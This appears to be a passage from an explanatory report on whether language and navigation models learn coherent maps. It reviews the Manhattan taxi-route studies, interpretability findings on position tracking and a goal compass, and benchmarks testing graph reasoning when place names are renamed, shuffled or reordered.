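Size and amount of training alone do not seem to explain why the random-walk model handled detours better. It was 17 times the size of the shortest-path model and learned from about 39 times as much text. But the noisy model was just as large as the random-walk model and had more training, although on fewer distinct routes. It went through its 1.7 billion codes five times, for a total of about 8.4 billion, while the random-walk model went through its 4.7 billion once. The noisy model was still as fragile as the shortest-path model.

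The content of the routes seems to matter more. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, a news article about the study, suggests that random choices exposed the models to a wider variety of possible next steps. In the article, Vafa compares this to Othello, where two random players will make the bad moves that champions avoid, so a model trained on their games is exposed to everything the rules permit. The Othello results fit this explanation. With a 1% chance of a random detour, the model trained on championship games finished 66% of its games legally, compared with 99% for the one trained on artificial games.

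Shortest paths also contain no wrong turns, so the models trained on them, like Xia and colleagues' model, are trained on no examples of a traveller recovering from one.

Two later studies retrained models on the Manhattan data. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, used the shortest paths and got nearly the same results as the original. Over 1,000 trips with a 1% chance of a detour, their standard model scored 0.692 on detours and 0.108 on compression. They then tried to fix the problem by training the model to predict up to eight moves ahead instead of one, and by tying those predictions to the network's internal state at the later moves. The best version reached only 0.733 on detours and 0.143 on compression.

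Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used the random walks. Performance had not levelled off after one pass through the data, so they made six. Their network had as many layers as the original large model but was narrower, with only 88 million parameters. With a 75% chance of a random detour, their standard model completed 85% of its trips. When they also trained it to predict its own next internal state, it completed 95%, and training it to predict several moves ahead worked equally well. Compression rose to 0.65 for the standard model and 0.71 for the version that predicted its internal state.

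These figures are not directly comparable with the original 0.74, because Teoh and colleagues tested only trips whose shortest route was at most 50 moves, while Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100. Still, across the two studies, predicting several moves ahead cut failures by two-thirds for a model trained on random walks but by less than a tenth for one trained on shortest paths. An improved training method evidently does little for a model whose training routes never include a recovery from a detour.

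### Drawing the map

In the most famous part of the study, Vafa and colleagues drew a map of what Manhattan would have to look like for the random-walk model's directions to be correct. They generated 6,400 routes between randomly chosen places and wrote a program to draw the streets those routes require.

The program starts with every real intersection in its real location and no streets. When a route is legal, it draws the real streets along it. When a route contains an illegal move, it invents a street that leaves the intersection in the direction the model gave. It tries every intersection within half a mile as the street's other end and picks the one that allows the most remaining moves. It gives no intersection more than four exits, the most any real intersection has.

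In the resulting map, some streets are labeled "northwest" but run east, and others would need flyovers to cross other streets. Loosening the limits on the number of exits and the length of streets did not make the map coherent.

The researchers tested whether a few mistakes in the routes were enough to produce such a tangled map. About 20% of the model's routes were invalid, so they took correct routes, corrupted 20% of them by relabelling a move at random, and ran the same program. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They conclude that the model's invalid routes are not just random errors made with a correct map.

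That inference is sound but limited, because the two kinds of error also affect the program's map differently. After a relabelled move, the rest of the route still fits the real streets from the next intersection onwards, so the program can usually repair the error with a short street in roughly the right place. If the model has lost track of its position, its remaining moves fit some other part of town, and the program has to draw a long false street to get there. The control therefore rules out careless labelling, but the model could still have a good map and sometimes mistake its position on it.

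The drawing method also causes some of the errors in the map. It failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes, although only about 1,280 were invalid. At least 700 valid routes therefore did not fit on the final map, presumably because false streets from earlier routes were already in the way.

### What the conclusion rests on

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their models are "very far from recovering the true street map", and that this is why the models break down when a driver has to leave the route. All of the evidence comes from the models' output, namely the moves they choose and the probabilities they give. The researchers designed the measures this way so that anyone can apply them to a model without looking inside it.

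The evidence against the two models trained on shortest paths is strong. They fail the compression test at the standard threshold, and a single detour is usually enough to make them fail a trip. MIT's article goes further and says that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That overstates the result for the random-walk model, which still completed three trips in four when three moves in four were out of its control. The case against that model rests on its compression score, which changes with the threshold, and on the drawn map. Both would look much the same if the model had learned the streets but sometimes failed to track its position, as Beckmann and colleagues argue after examining the network's internal activity.

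## What goes wrong inside the Manhattan model

Suppose a traveller at the Mill in the toy town tries to go west, where there is no road. The traveller's map may show a road that doesn't exist, or the map may be right and the traveller may think they are at the Harbour, which does have a road going west. Someone who sees only the attempted move can't tell which mistake caused it.

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks. They concluded that the model has an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes loses track of its position on that map.

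### Reading the taxi's position

The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It passes each code in the route through 48 layers, and each layer produces a list of 1,600 numbers. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with 1,600 dimensions.

Beckmann and colleagues found the part of the arrow that depends on the taxi's position by averaging the activity over many visits to an intersection and subtracting the overall average. This gives a direction specific to that intersection. They then read the taxi's position on new rides by finding the intersection whose average activity was closest to the current activity. This method only compares activity with averages, so it has less capacity than a trained probe to compute the position itself instead of reading it from the activity.

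At the 18th layer, the method gave the correct intersection 99.7% of the time. A trained linear probe was correct 98.1% of the time. The method was also reliable across the city. It was right on at least 90% of visits at 99.6% of intersections, and on 77.8% of visits at the worst one.

The model could find its position by adding up all the moves since the start, or by updating a recent position. In rides about 30 moves long, erasing the position information from earlier steps reduced the accuracy of the current position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. When the last six positions were left intact, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the record of past moves instead left accuracy at 99.0%. The model therefore keeps a running position and relies mostly on the last few positions to update it.

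### Moving the taxi by editing its position

To find out whether the model uses this position to choose its next move, Beckmann and colleagues used an edit they call teleportation.

Suppose the destination has one intersection just to its west and another just to its south. A taxi should go east from the western one and north from the southern one. The researchers gave the model a short ride ending at the western intersection. In the 11th layer's activations, they subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the direction for the southern one. If the model uses this information, its top choice should change from east to north.

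The edit made the model choose the right new move in 93% of 200 test scenes. The model never chose that move without an edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead. In a larger run, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections tested, and in at least one scene for 99.3%.

This is good evidence that the model uses its position to choose moves. But in every scene the taxi was one move from its start and one from its destination, and the model's worst failures come much later in a trip.

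### Are the streets there too?

A map also has to show the roads leading out of each intersection. The researchers passed each intersection's average activity through the model's own output stage, which turns activity into probabilities for the next move. They counted a move as legal if its probability was above 1%, and recovered the exact set of exits for 99.4% of intersections.

They ran two tests of whether the model also encodes where each street leads. In the first, they inserted the direction for one intersection into an otherwise averaged prompt, supplied a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. With 4,516 candidates, random guessing would almost never succeed.

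In the second test, they trained a probe for each of the eight moves to predict where that move would lead, whether or not the taxi took it. The probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections left out of the training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

The model may still encode the 23.4% of streets that missed first place in the first test. When the researchers followed a smaller model through training, its top-five score on this test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while its probe score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They suspect the artificial prompt is responsible, because it contains only one earlier position and the model normally uses several. They therefore count a pass as evidence that the model encodes a street, but do not count a fail as evidence against it. That is reasonable, but it means the test can only confirm the map. The probes show that the information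 is present, but not that the model uses it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the exits than for where they lead.

### A compass that points to the destination

Information about exits keeps the taxi on the road but isn't enough to get it to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a second mechanism for reaching the destination, which they call the goal compass. It is a two-dimensional slice of the model's activity in which the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Half of the readings were within 18.1 degrees of the true bearing.

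When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing for 12 moves, the taxi headed that way, and the typical error was again 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the model reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, although more than 99% of its moves were still legal. Removing a random slice of the same size made no difference.

Another direction in the model's internal activity controls how much its routes wander. Because the model was trained on random walks, its routes in one test were 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Subtracting this direction made them more direct, at 1.26 times the shortest path, but the share of trips ending at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%.

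### Thousands of intersections in a small space

Neural networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions of these features can't all be at right angles, so a signal along one also registers partly along its neighbours. Similarly, only two arrows on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, so if we draw five, some of them must overlap.

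The Manhattan model has directions for 4,516 intersections, and 90% of their variation fits into 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. At that angle, a signal of strength 100 for the right intersection also registers as 67 for the neighbour.

This does no harm as long as the signal is strong. In their repairs, the researchers restored weak position signals to a strength of 509. At that level, the neighbour registers about 341, which is 168 below the true intersection. In the worst failures, the typical strength was 171, which shrinks the gap to about 56. The noise, meaning unrelated activity along other intersections' directions, is typically about that large, so a wrong intersection can register most strongly. The model may then choose a move that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is.

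Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, a pattern Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their exits, and 91% were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

If the model confuses two intersections in different parts of the city that both allow only north and east, its next move is still legal, and it can then correct itself using its record of recent positions. When the model recovered from a mix-up, the right and wrong intersections typically had all their exits in common. When it mistook an intersection for a partly similar one and made an illegal move, the two typically shared only a third of their exits. The arrangement probably makes confusion between similar intersections more common but less harmful.

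### Why long trips go wrong

Beckmann and colleagues generated more trips of the kind used to draw the map of Manhattan. The model reached its destination on 81% of them and made an illegal move on 8.5%. In more than half of its failures, therefore, it stayed on real streets but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

They sorted the illegal moves by what was happening inside the network just before:

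- In 25% of cases, a partly similar intersection had become the strongest.
- In 24%, the right intersection was still the strongest, but several wrong ones were active too and together promoted an illegal move.
- In 29%, the signal was so weak that an almost unrelated intersection had taken over.
- In 16%, a feature that promotes giving up was active, and the noise was unusually high.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model picked its moves at random, weighted by their probabilities, and occasionally picked a very unlikely one.

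The position signal is usually weaker when the destination is far away. When the researchers changed only the destination, from a near one to a distant one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases. They do not know why. Normally the signal gets stronger as a trip goes on, but on these trips it dropped sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 5.4% of the steps in these trips met both conditions, but those steps produced 57% of the illegal moves.

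The model had almost no training on this. Its training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the test trips. In rides like those used for training, only 0.1% of steps were this late in the ride and this far from the destination.

Repeated detours push the taxi into this region. Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 trips in which they replaced an average of three in four moves with the legal move the model ranked lowest. That move nearly always leads away from the destination, so by the 60th move the taxi was typically about 30 moves away. The model completed 63.6% of the trips, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%.

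A single forced move did not weaken the position signal any more than a move the model generated. This fits the original detour results, in which the random-walk model did poorly only when most of its moves were forced.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the model's activity indicated the same, correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed because of errors in the continuations that the test checks, not because the model failed to recognise a place reached by a different route.

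To confirm this, they kept the pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.167 for destinations more than 60 moves away. The test therefore measures both how well the model handles long trips and whether it has a coherent internal map.

### Reinforcing the correct position

If a weak position signal causes these failures, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues calculated the taxi's true position after every move and added the direction for that intersection to the model's activity. The share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, detour success from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691.

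The model could not have done this on its own, because the researchers supplied the correct position at every step. But the test shows that the rest of the network can use a correct position well, which would be hard to explain if the model's internal map were incoherent.

But 28.1% of the detour trips still failed, so the repair prevented only about a quarter of the failures. Part of the reason may be that it strengthened the signal without removing the noise. When a partly similar intersection had taken over, removing the noise cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%, while strengthening the signal cut it by 56%. Some trips also fail because the taxi stops in the wrong place, and a clearer position may not prevent that.

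The researchers do not break down the failures that remained after the repair, so some could come from mistakes in the map. The map's exits were not exactly right for 0.6% of intersections, or about 27. The experiment shows that losing track of its position causes a good part of the model's failures, but does not establish that it causes all of them.

### The shortest-path models are not rescued

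The defence applies only to models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two original models trained on shortest paths and on two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues.

| Model | Intersections read well | Exits exactly right | Street probe | Compass error | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
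| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 22.3% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 96.9% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

An intersection counts as "read well" if the reading is right on at least 90% of visits. The compass error is how far the taxi strays from a bearing the researchers impose. "Next-latent" is a training method explained below.

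The shortest-path models track direction well enough to be useful, but they track their location poorly. This is enough for ordinary trips, which resemble their training routes, but it doesn't help after a detour, when the right move depends on which streets lead out of an unexpected location.

The 12.7% can be consistent with the 2024 study, in which a linear probe found the current intersection in the same model with 91% accuracy, because the two figures measure different things. Vafa and colleagues trained the probe and averaged its accuracy over all the steps of the test routes, so busy intersections counted for more. The 12.7% is a share of intersections, so each one counts equally.

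For example, suppose 95 of 100 visits in the toy town are to the School, the Market and the Harbour, and five are to the Mill and the Station. A reader that is always right about the first three places and always wrong about the other two has an average accuracy of 95%, but it reads only three of the five places correctly.

The result also depends on the method of reading. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% with a trained probe, close to the 2024 figure, and 53.9% with their method of averages. So the model contains a good deal of information about its position, but not in the simple form found in the random-walk model. It also uses that information less. The teleportation edit worked in 26.8% of scenes in the shortest-path model, compared with at least 82% in each of the random-walk models.

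### How training changes the map

The type of route used in training makes by far the largest difference in the table, but the training method also matters. A transformer can look back at every earlier step of a route, so ordinary training does not force it to keep a compact summary of where the taxi is. Teoh and colleagues proposed next-latent prediction, which encourages the model to keep one. A small extra network, used only during training, has to predict the model's next internal state from just its current state and the next move. It can do this only if the current state already contains everything that matters about the route so far.

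The method suits street maps because predicting the next state after "north" requires knowing where north leads. The street probe's score rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but detour success rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Teoh and colleagues reported a much larger gain in detour success, from 85% to 95%. They used random detours on a different selection of trips, while Beckmann and colleagues used the legal moves that the model ranked lowest.

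Similar rates of lasting mix-ups may explain why the harder test showed so little gain. On long trips without detours, the wrong intersection was strongest at 0.24% of steps in the model with next-latent training, compared with 0.56% in the ordinary small model. But the model with next-latent training recovered within five moves only 77.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary one. Multiplying each mix-up rate by the share of mix-ups that lasted beyond five moves gives about 0.05% of steps for both models, and about 0.5% for the large model.

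The large model's extra size did not help it, but the comparison is not a fair test of size because the small models went through the training data six times and the large one only once.

The order in which a model learns also matters. Beckmann and colleagues trained a small random-walk model for 300,000 updates and tested it along the way. After 3,000 updates, it had the exact exits for 98.0% of intersections, but only 21.8% could be read well. It had apparently learned to group places by their exits before it could tell them apart. Detour success came later, along with precise positions, rising from 4% after 1,500 updates to 29% after 10,000 and 77% at the end.

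In a small example from Zhong and colleagues, a model that predicted several moves ahead started, in effect, to learn a street that doesn't exist. The example has two routes, one from A through C to E and another from B through D to E. By predicting two moves ahead, the model learned that both C and D lead to E. This also strengthened the link from A to D, which appears in neither route.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in an artificial street network with 100 places. A model trained to predict one step ahead assigned legal moves a total probability of 99.8%, and one trained to predict four steps ahead assigned them 98.9%. When Zhong and colleagues tied the longer predictions to the model's own later states, which reflect every step in between, the total rose to 99.4%.

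On the Manhattan shortest paths, their best version raised the position probe's accuracy from 92.6% to 96.7%. Its detour score hardly improved, so making the position easier for the probe to read did not make the model much better at using it.

Baumgartner and colleagues found similar differences in their much smaller 4 × 4 grids. In the model trained on random walks, a probe recovered each place's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93 by the eighth layer. The last layers grouped places by their exits, with the central places in one cluster and each corner in its own. This is the same arrangement as affordance packing, in a different model and environment.

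The shortest-path model instead had nearly identical activity for places that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. A place on the top edge and its mirror image on the bottom edge have different exits, so confusing them can easily lead to an illegal move. Further training on random walks raised the model's score on straight paths across a 5 × 5 grid from 3.6% to 78%. The models differed in their task as well as their routes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the routes.

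### Having a map and using it

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a network could store a map in one part of its activity and compute its answers entirely from another. A probe would find the map, but changing the map would not change the answers. The paper therefore distinguishes between a network that contains a "world model", meaning a simplified representation of its environment, and one whose world model affects its output.

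By this standard, the evidence that the Manhattan model uses its map is strong for the current intersection and the goal compass, because editing either one changes the taxi's route in the expected way. The evidence is weaker for the geographic layout. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from the model's activity with an R² of 0.988, but did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

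Li and colleagues also argue that perfect answers do not prove that a network has a world model, since a long enough lookup table could predict a game of tic-tac-toe. Vafa and colleagues judge a model by its behaviour, and say it has recovered the map only if it allows exactly the legal sequences of moves. The random-walk model fails that test regardless of what it represents internally. The two Manhattan studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The behavioural test is the better guide to whether a passenger will arrive, while testing the model's internals is more useful for finding what needs fixing.

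Models can also build a map from the prompt and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed common, unrelated words on a grid and gave models a long random walk between neighbouring words. They tested three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, all open models. As the walk went on, the models' internal representations generally came to reflect the grid, with those of neighbouring words becoming more alike.

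The models could usually continue a walk with a valid word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, even though their internal activity reflected the grid at least as well. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert", meaning that the model has it but does not use it for the task.

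A second task relied more directly on the map. After the walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models got about 40% right on a 4 × 4 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of them scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Some versions partly succeeded when the words were arranged in a line, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Inferring a map from a walk is therefore much harder for a model than using a map written out in its prompt.

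## Renaming and confusing places

When a prompt contains the whole map, researchers can rename every place and still know the right answer. Many models score differently after the renaming, even though the roads are unchanged.

### Why new names leave the route alone

Suppose we give every place in the toy town an invented name. The School becomes Tarn, the Market becomes Velm, the Harbour becomes Osk, the Station becomes Pell and the Mill becomes Dru.

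- Tarn to Velm: 3 km, heading east
- Velm to Osk: 2 km, heading north
- Velm to Pell: 1 km, heading south
- Tarn to Dru: 2 km, heading north
- Dru to Osk: 4 km, heading east

The shortest route from Tarn to Osk is still 5 km long and goes through Velm, the new name for the Market. On any map, renaming places leaves the shortest route the same, because a route's length is the sum of its road lengths and renaming doesn't change those lengths.

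The argument holds only if every place has its own name. Suppose we rename both the Market and the Mill "Bridge". The list now has two roads from the School to Bridge, of 3 km and 2 km, and two from Bridge to the Harbour, of 2 km and 4 km. A reader who takes Bridge for a single place will pick the shorter road each time and get 2 + 2 = 4 km. That route doesn't exist, because the first road ends at the Mill and the second starts at the Market.

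A reader can also mistake one place for two. The literal reader at the start of the report did this after seeing the Market's new name in only one line of the list, and had to go round by the Mill. This mistake makes roads disappear and usually leads to a longer route, whereas merging two places creates connections that don't exist and can lead to a route that nobody can follow.

### Three ways a name can mislead a model

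Splitting and merging are matching errors, in which the model fails to connect a name to the right place on the map. Two other faults can make a model's score depend on the names.

One kind of error is a pattern error, where the model relies on a familiar order of names. If a map is a single line of ten places labelled A to J, a model can give the route from A to J by listing the letters in alphabetical order, without using the roads. Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024), in *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?*, used maps like this and then shuffled the labels. Early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 did worse with shuffled labels, even on a simple line, although the test had only ten examples per setting.

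The other is a knowledge error, where the model answers from what it knows about a real place instead of from the map it was given. This can only happen with names the model already knows, so a test with invented names can't detect it.

### Eight models under four naming schemes

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIN*, asked eight models for the shortest path through a network, using four naming schemes:

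- Ordered labels, such as 0, 1 and 2
- Random numbers, such as 8392 and 104
- Meaningful names, such as "Xundral View" and "Knights Market"
- A mixed scheme of garbled strings and aliases, such as "0x9A_err", which the text also calls "Start_Pt"

They posed the questions both as plain graph problems and as stories, such as a family looking for the shortest walk to a hospital. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers for the plain questions, followed by the percentage for the stories.

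| Model | Ordered | Random | Meaningful | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 83 / 72 | 67 / 77 | 75 / 68 | 70 / 65 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (reasoning) | 97 / 86 | 92 / 95 | 93 / 92 | 97 / 90 |
| Qwen-Plus | 80 / 73 | 82 / 76 | 82 / 84 | 84 / 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 / 57 | 13 / 68 | 52 / 65 | 40 / 57 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 37 / 21 | 23 / 14 | 42 / 26 | 23 / 18 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 62 / 50 | 52 / 45 | 58 / 50 | 60 / 48 |
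| Qwen3-4B | 60 / 53 | 40 / 43 | 52 / 47 | 52 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10 / 10 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 3 | 13 / 8 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the first five models as closed and the last three as open. All three open models did worse with random numbers than with ordered labels, by an average of 12 points on the plain questions and 6 on the stories. The researchers suggest that these models rely on number sequences or meaningful words rather than the graph's structure, which would be a pattern error.

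By contrast, four of the five closed models, all but GPT-5-nano, did better on the stories with meaningful names than with ordered labels. Four of the five also did better with random numbers than with ordered labels. The researchers suggest that these models are too adapted to rich contexts and so handle abstract symbols less well, but this does not explain the second result, because random numbers are just as abstract. Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a model can confuse a place called 7 with a distance of 7 km. This is much less likely with a place called 8392.

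The labels "open" and "closed" are also misleading, since the closed group includes DeepSeek 3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights anyone can download. The three models in the open group are all small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and based on Qwen. The difference between the groups may therefore be due more to size or model family than to openness.

Most of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much on their own. Judging from the percentages, each score is based on only about 43 to 60 questions, so DeepSeek 3.2's drop from 97% to 92% is a difference of three questions. If we treat the two sets of questions as independent, scores near 50% would have to differ by about 18 points between naming schemes for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's gap is well above that, with 13% on random numbers and 52% on meaningful names. The names can't fully explain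 this gap, because the same model scored 68% with random numbers in the stories.

The aliases lowered scores surprisingly little. Averaged over the eight models, scores with the mixed scheme were less than 2 points below those with ordered labels in both forms of the question. Random numbers lowered scores by 10 points on the plain questions but did not lower them on the stories. However, in Yuan and colleagues' example of the mixed scheme, the model is told outright that two names belong to the same place. Matching the names would be harder if the model had to infer this.

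Meaningful names also helped an older model, GPT-4. *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 identified connections in a network of dictionary entries slightly more accurately when the prompt used the words themselves instead of ID codes. When the prompt listed each entry's neighbours, the average scores were 77% with words and 74% with ID codes. But GPT-4 may have already known how some of the words were related, so the higher score doesn't show that it read the network any better.

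### Teaching a model to ignore the names

Yuan and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to handle renamed places. The model reads the question, writes out the map as a structured list of places and roads, and passes the list to a program that computes the answer. If the list is correct, the program finds the right route whatever the places are called.

During training, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for a correct list. The second reward is the number of roads in both the true map and the model's list, divided by the number in either. Suppose the model copies the toy map but writes 5 km instead of 3 km for the road from the School to the Market. Four roads match. The true road and the wrong one count separately, so there are six roads in total, and the reward is 4/6, or about 0.67.

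The trained model wrote out the whole map without an error for 97.3% of 2,760 test questions, which covered shortest paths and five other kinds of graph problem. Without the second reward, this fell to 63.1%, although the model still got about 95% of the individual roads right. With dozens of roads on a map, a few mistakes per hundred roads are enough to put at least one error in many of the maps.

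Variety in the names also mattered. Without it, the model's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.2%, and the standard deviation of its scores across naming schemes rose from 0.7 to about 6 points. This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can learn to ignore names, and that it needs to see the same kinds of map under many different names to do so.

The full training made no difference to scores on shortest-path problems in familiar scenarios, where a model trained only to imitate correct examples already scored 99.6%. It helped on scenarios and names absent from training, where the fully trained model scored 88.0% across all six kinds of problem, compared with 73.3% for imitation alone.

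GPT-5-nano, which had no such training, scored 72.2% on shortest paths without a route-finding program and 73.4% with one. This small difference is consistent with the model mainly having difficulty reading the map, but trouble calling the program would produce the same result. The trained model had little trouble matching names by the end, with only 23 of its 2,760 lists containing the wrong set of places.

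### New labels or a new order?

Renaming places can also change the order of the roads in the prompt. If we sort the toy map's roads alphabetically after giving the places their invented names, the road from Dru to Osk moves from the end of the list to the beginning. A drop in the score could then come from the new names or the new order.

Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, tested these two changes separately. They used 49 kinds of graph problem, with 100 examples of each, and labelled every place with a number. The six models were two sizes each of Qwen2.5, gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) and G1, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on graph problems. The researchers always took each model's most likely answer so that random variation would not affect the comparison.

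To test the effect of the labels, the researchers randomly renumbered the places in each graph ten times and sorted the roads after each renumbering. This changed G1's accuracy more than Qwen's. One reason is that G1 had learned shortcuts from the numbering. In one task, the model has to pair up places from two groups, and in the original data the first group always had the lowest numbers. A model could therefore guess which places belonged to each group without using the connections. Renumbering removed this pattern, and G1's accuracy fell.

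When the answer was a number, however, G1's answers varied less than Qwen's from one renumbering to the next. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mainly to G1 being right more often. A model that correctly answers "5 km" under all ten sets of labels is perfectly consistent, whether or not it has learned to ignore labels in general. But on some of the hardest problems, G1's answers became more stable without becoming noticeably more accurate.

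The accuracy comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of new labels from the effect of list order. The original lists follow a search outwards from place 1, while the renumbered lists are sorted by number. Sorting alone, with no renumbering, lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 41% to 30% on shortest paths. The difference is only 11 questions out of 100, but some of the apparent effect of new labels on this task could come from the order. A cleaner test would sort both the original and renumbered graphs before comparing them.

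The order of the roads has a much clearer effect. On shortest paths, the 7-billion-parameter G1 scored 74% with a sorted list of roads and 49% with a shuffled one. Qwen, which had no special training, scored 30% and 31%, respectively. The extra training made the model much better at finding routes, but a good part of the improvement depended on the list being sorted. The gpt-oss models' scores were fairly steady in comparison.

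Unlike renaming places, shuffling the list of roads makes the roads from each place harder to find. Most of the roads from the Market are next to each other in a sorted list but could be anywhere in a shuffled one, so the model has to search the whole list every time it reaches a new place. Results from another prompt format support this explanation. When each place had its own line listing all its neighbours, its roads stayed together even after the lines and neighbours were shuffled, and G1's score fell only from 72% to 70%.

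Renaming and reordering both preserve meaning, but a model may do worse after reordering because it has more searching to do. Renaming adds no work for a model that uses only the roads, so a drop in performance after renaming alone is better evidence that the model relies on something other than the map.

### Real names in the wrong places

All of these tests used numbers, letters or unfamiliar names. Real names can cause a different problem. Suppose we rename the School Paris, the Market Marseille, the Harbour Lille and the Mill Amiens. On this map, the shortest route from Paris to Lille goes through Marseille. In France, Amiens is roughly on the way from Paris to Lille, while Marseille is hundreds of kilometres in the opposite direction, so a model that relies on real geography will wrongly choose Amiens.

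Invented names like Velm and Dru can't cause this mistake, because the model has learned nothing about them. If we swap the labels Marseille and Amiens so that both are in their real positions, the same habit leads to the right answer. A test that leaves real names in their real positions therefore can't distinguish a model that uses the map from one that relies on what it learned about France. Shuffling the names distinguishes them, because we expect the second model to do worse with shuffled real names than with invented ones.

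Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *MAPWise*, using maps of the United States in which each state's colour represents a statistic, such as the share of people with health insurance. They chose 240 questions and changed the state names in two ways. In one version, every state had an imaginary name, so that Alabama became Aquilis, and the prompt included a dictionary of the new names and an instruction to use it. In the other, the states exchanged names, so that Alabama became Montana.

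These were the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model:

| Type of answer | Original names | Imaginary names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 59% | 53% | 63% |
| A single word | 35% | 24% | 25% |
| A count | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| A range of values | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| A list (share of correct states found) | 60% | 38% | 26% |

The scores mostly don't support the prediction. The model did worse with shuffled names than with imaginary ones only when it had to list states, finding 26% of the correct states with shuffled names and 38% with imaginary ones. For every other type of answer, it did as well or slightly better with shuffled names. With roughly 50 questions of each type, even the gap on the lists could be partly due to chance.

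We would most expect knowledge errors in lists, because the model has to produce several names and could take any of them from the real map. A yes-or-no answer or a count contains no names. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues similarly suggest that the models usually followed the instructions but went wrong when they had to write the altered names, by relying on what they already knew or making something up.

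But imaginary names are a poor baseline because the model has to reproduce words it has never seen on a map. Two smaller open models, Idefics and InternLM, scored zero on single-word answers with imaginary names, compared with 12.5% and 10.4% with shuffled names, which were real names they could write, such as "Montana". If this difficulty lowers scores on imaginary names, comparing the two could hide the harm that shuffled names do.

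The study also gives scores for GPT-4o, but they add little. In every cell of the published results for these maps, GPT-4o scores 1.5 to 3.1 points higher than Gemini, and in nearly every cell the gap is almost exactly 2 points. Two separate models would not normally differ by such a constant amount.

These maps had no roads, and the models are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would plan a route. A transit map would be a better test of the conflict between map and memory. Researchers could give a model three versions of a real underground map, one with the correct station names, one with invented names and one with the real names shuffled, and check whether each wrong route would have been right on the real network. A model that relied on memory would keep giving directions for the real system, whereas one that merely found the altered map difficult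 would make many kinds of mistakes.

The invented names should be easy to read and write, like Velm, and all three versions of the question should come with the same instructions. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as the one with the imaginary states.

### Misspelled, shared and missing names

Travellers can get a place name wrong by mistake, whereas researchers choose new names carefully. If someone in the toy town asks for the "Harbor", only one interpretation is sensible. If they ask for the "Mall", they could mean the Mill, which is one letter away, or the Market, which is closer in meaning. One is north of the School and the other is east, so a good assistant would ask which they meant.

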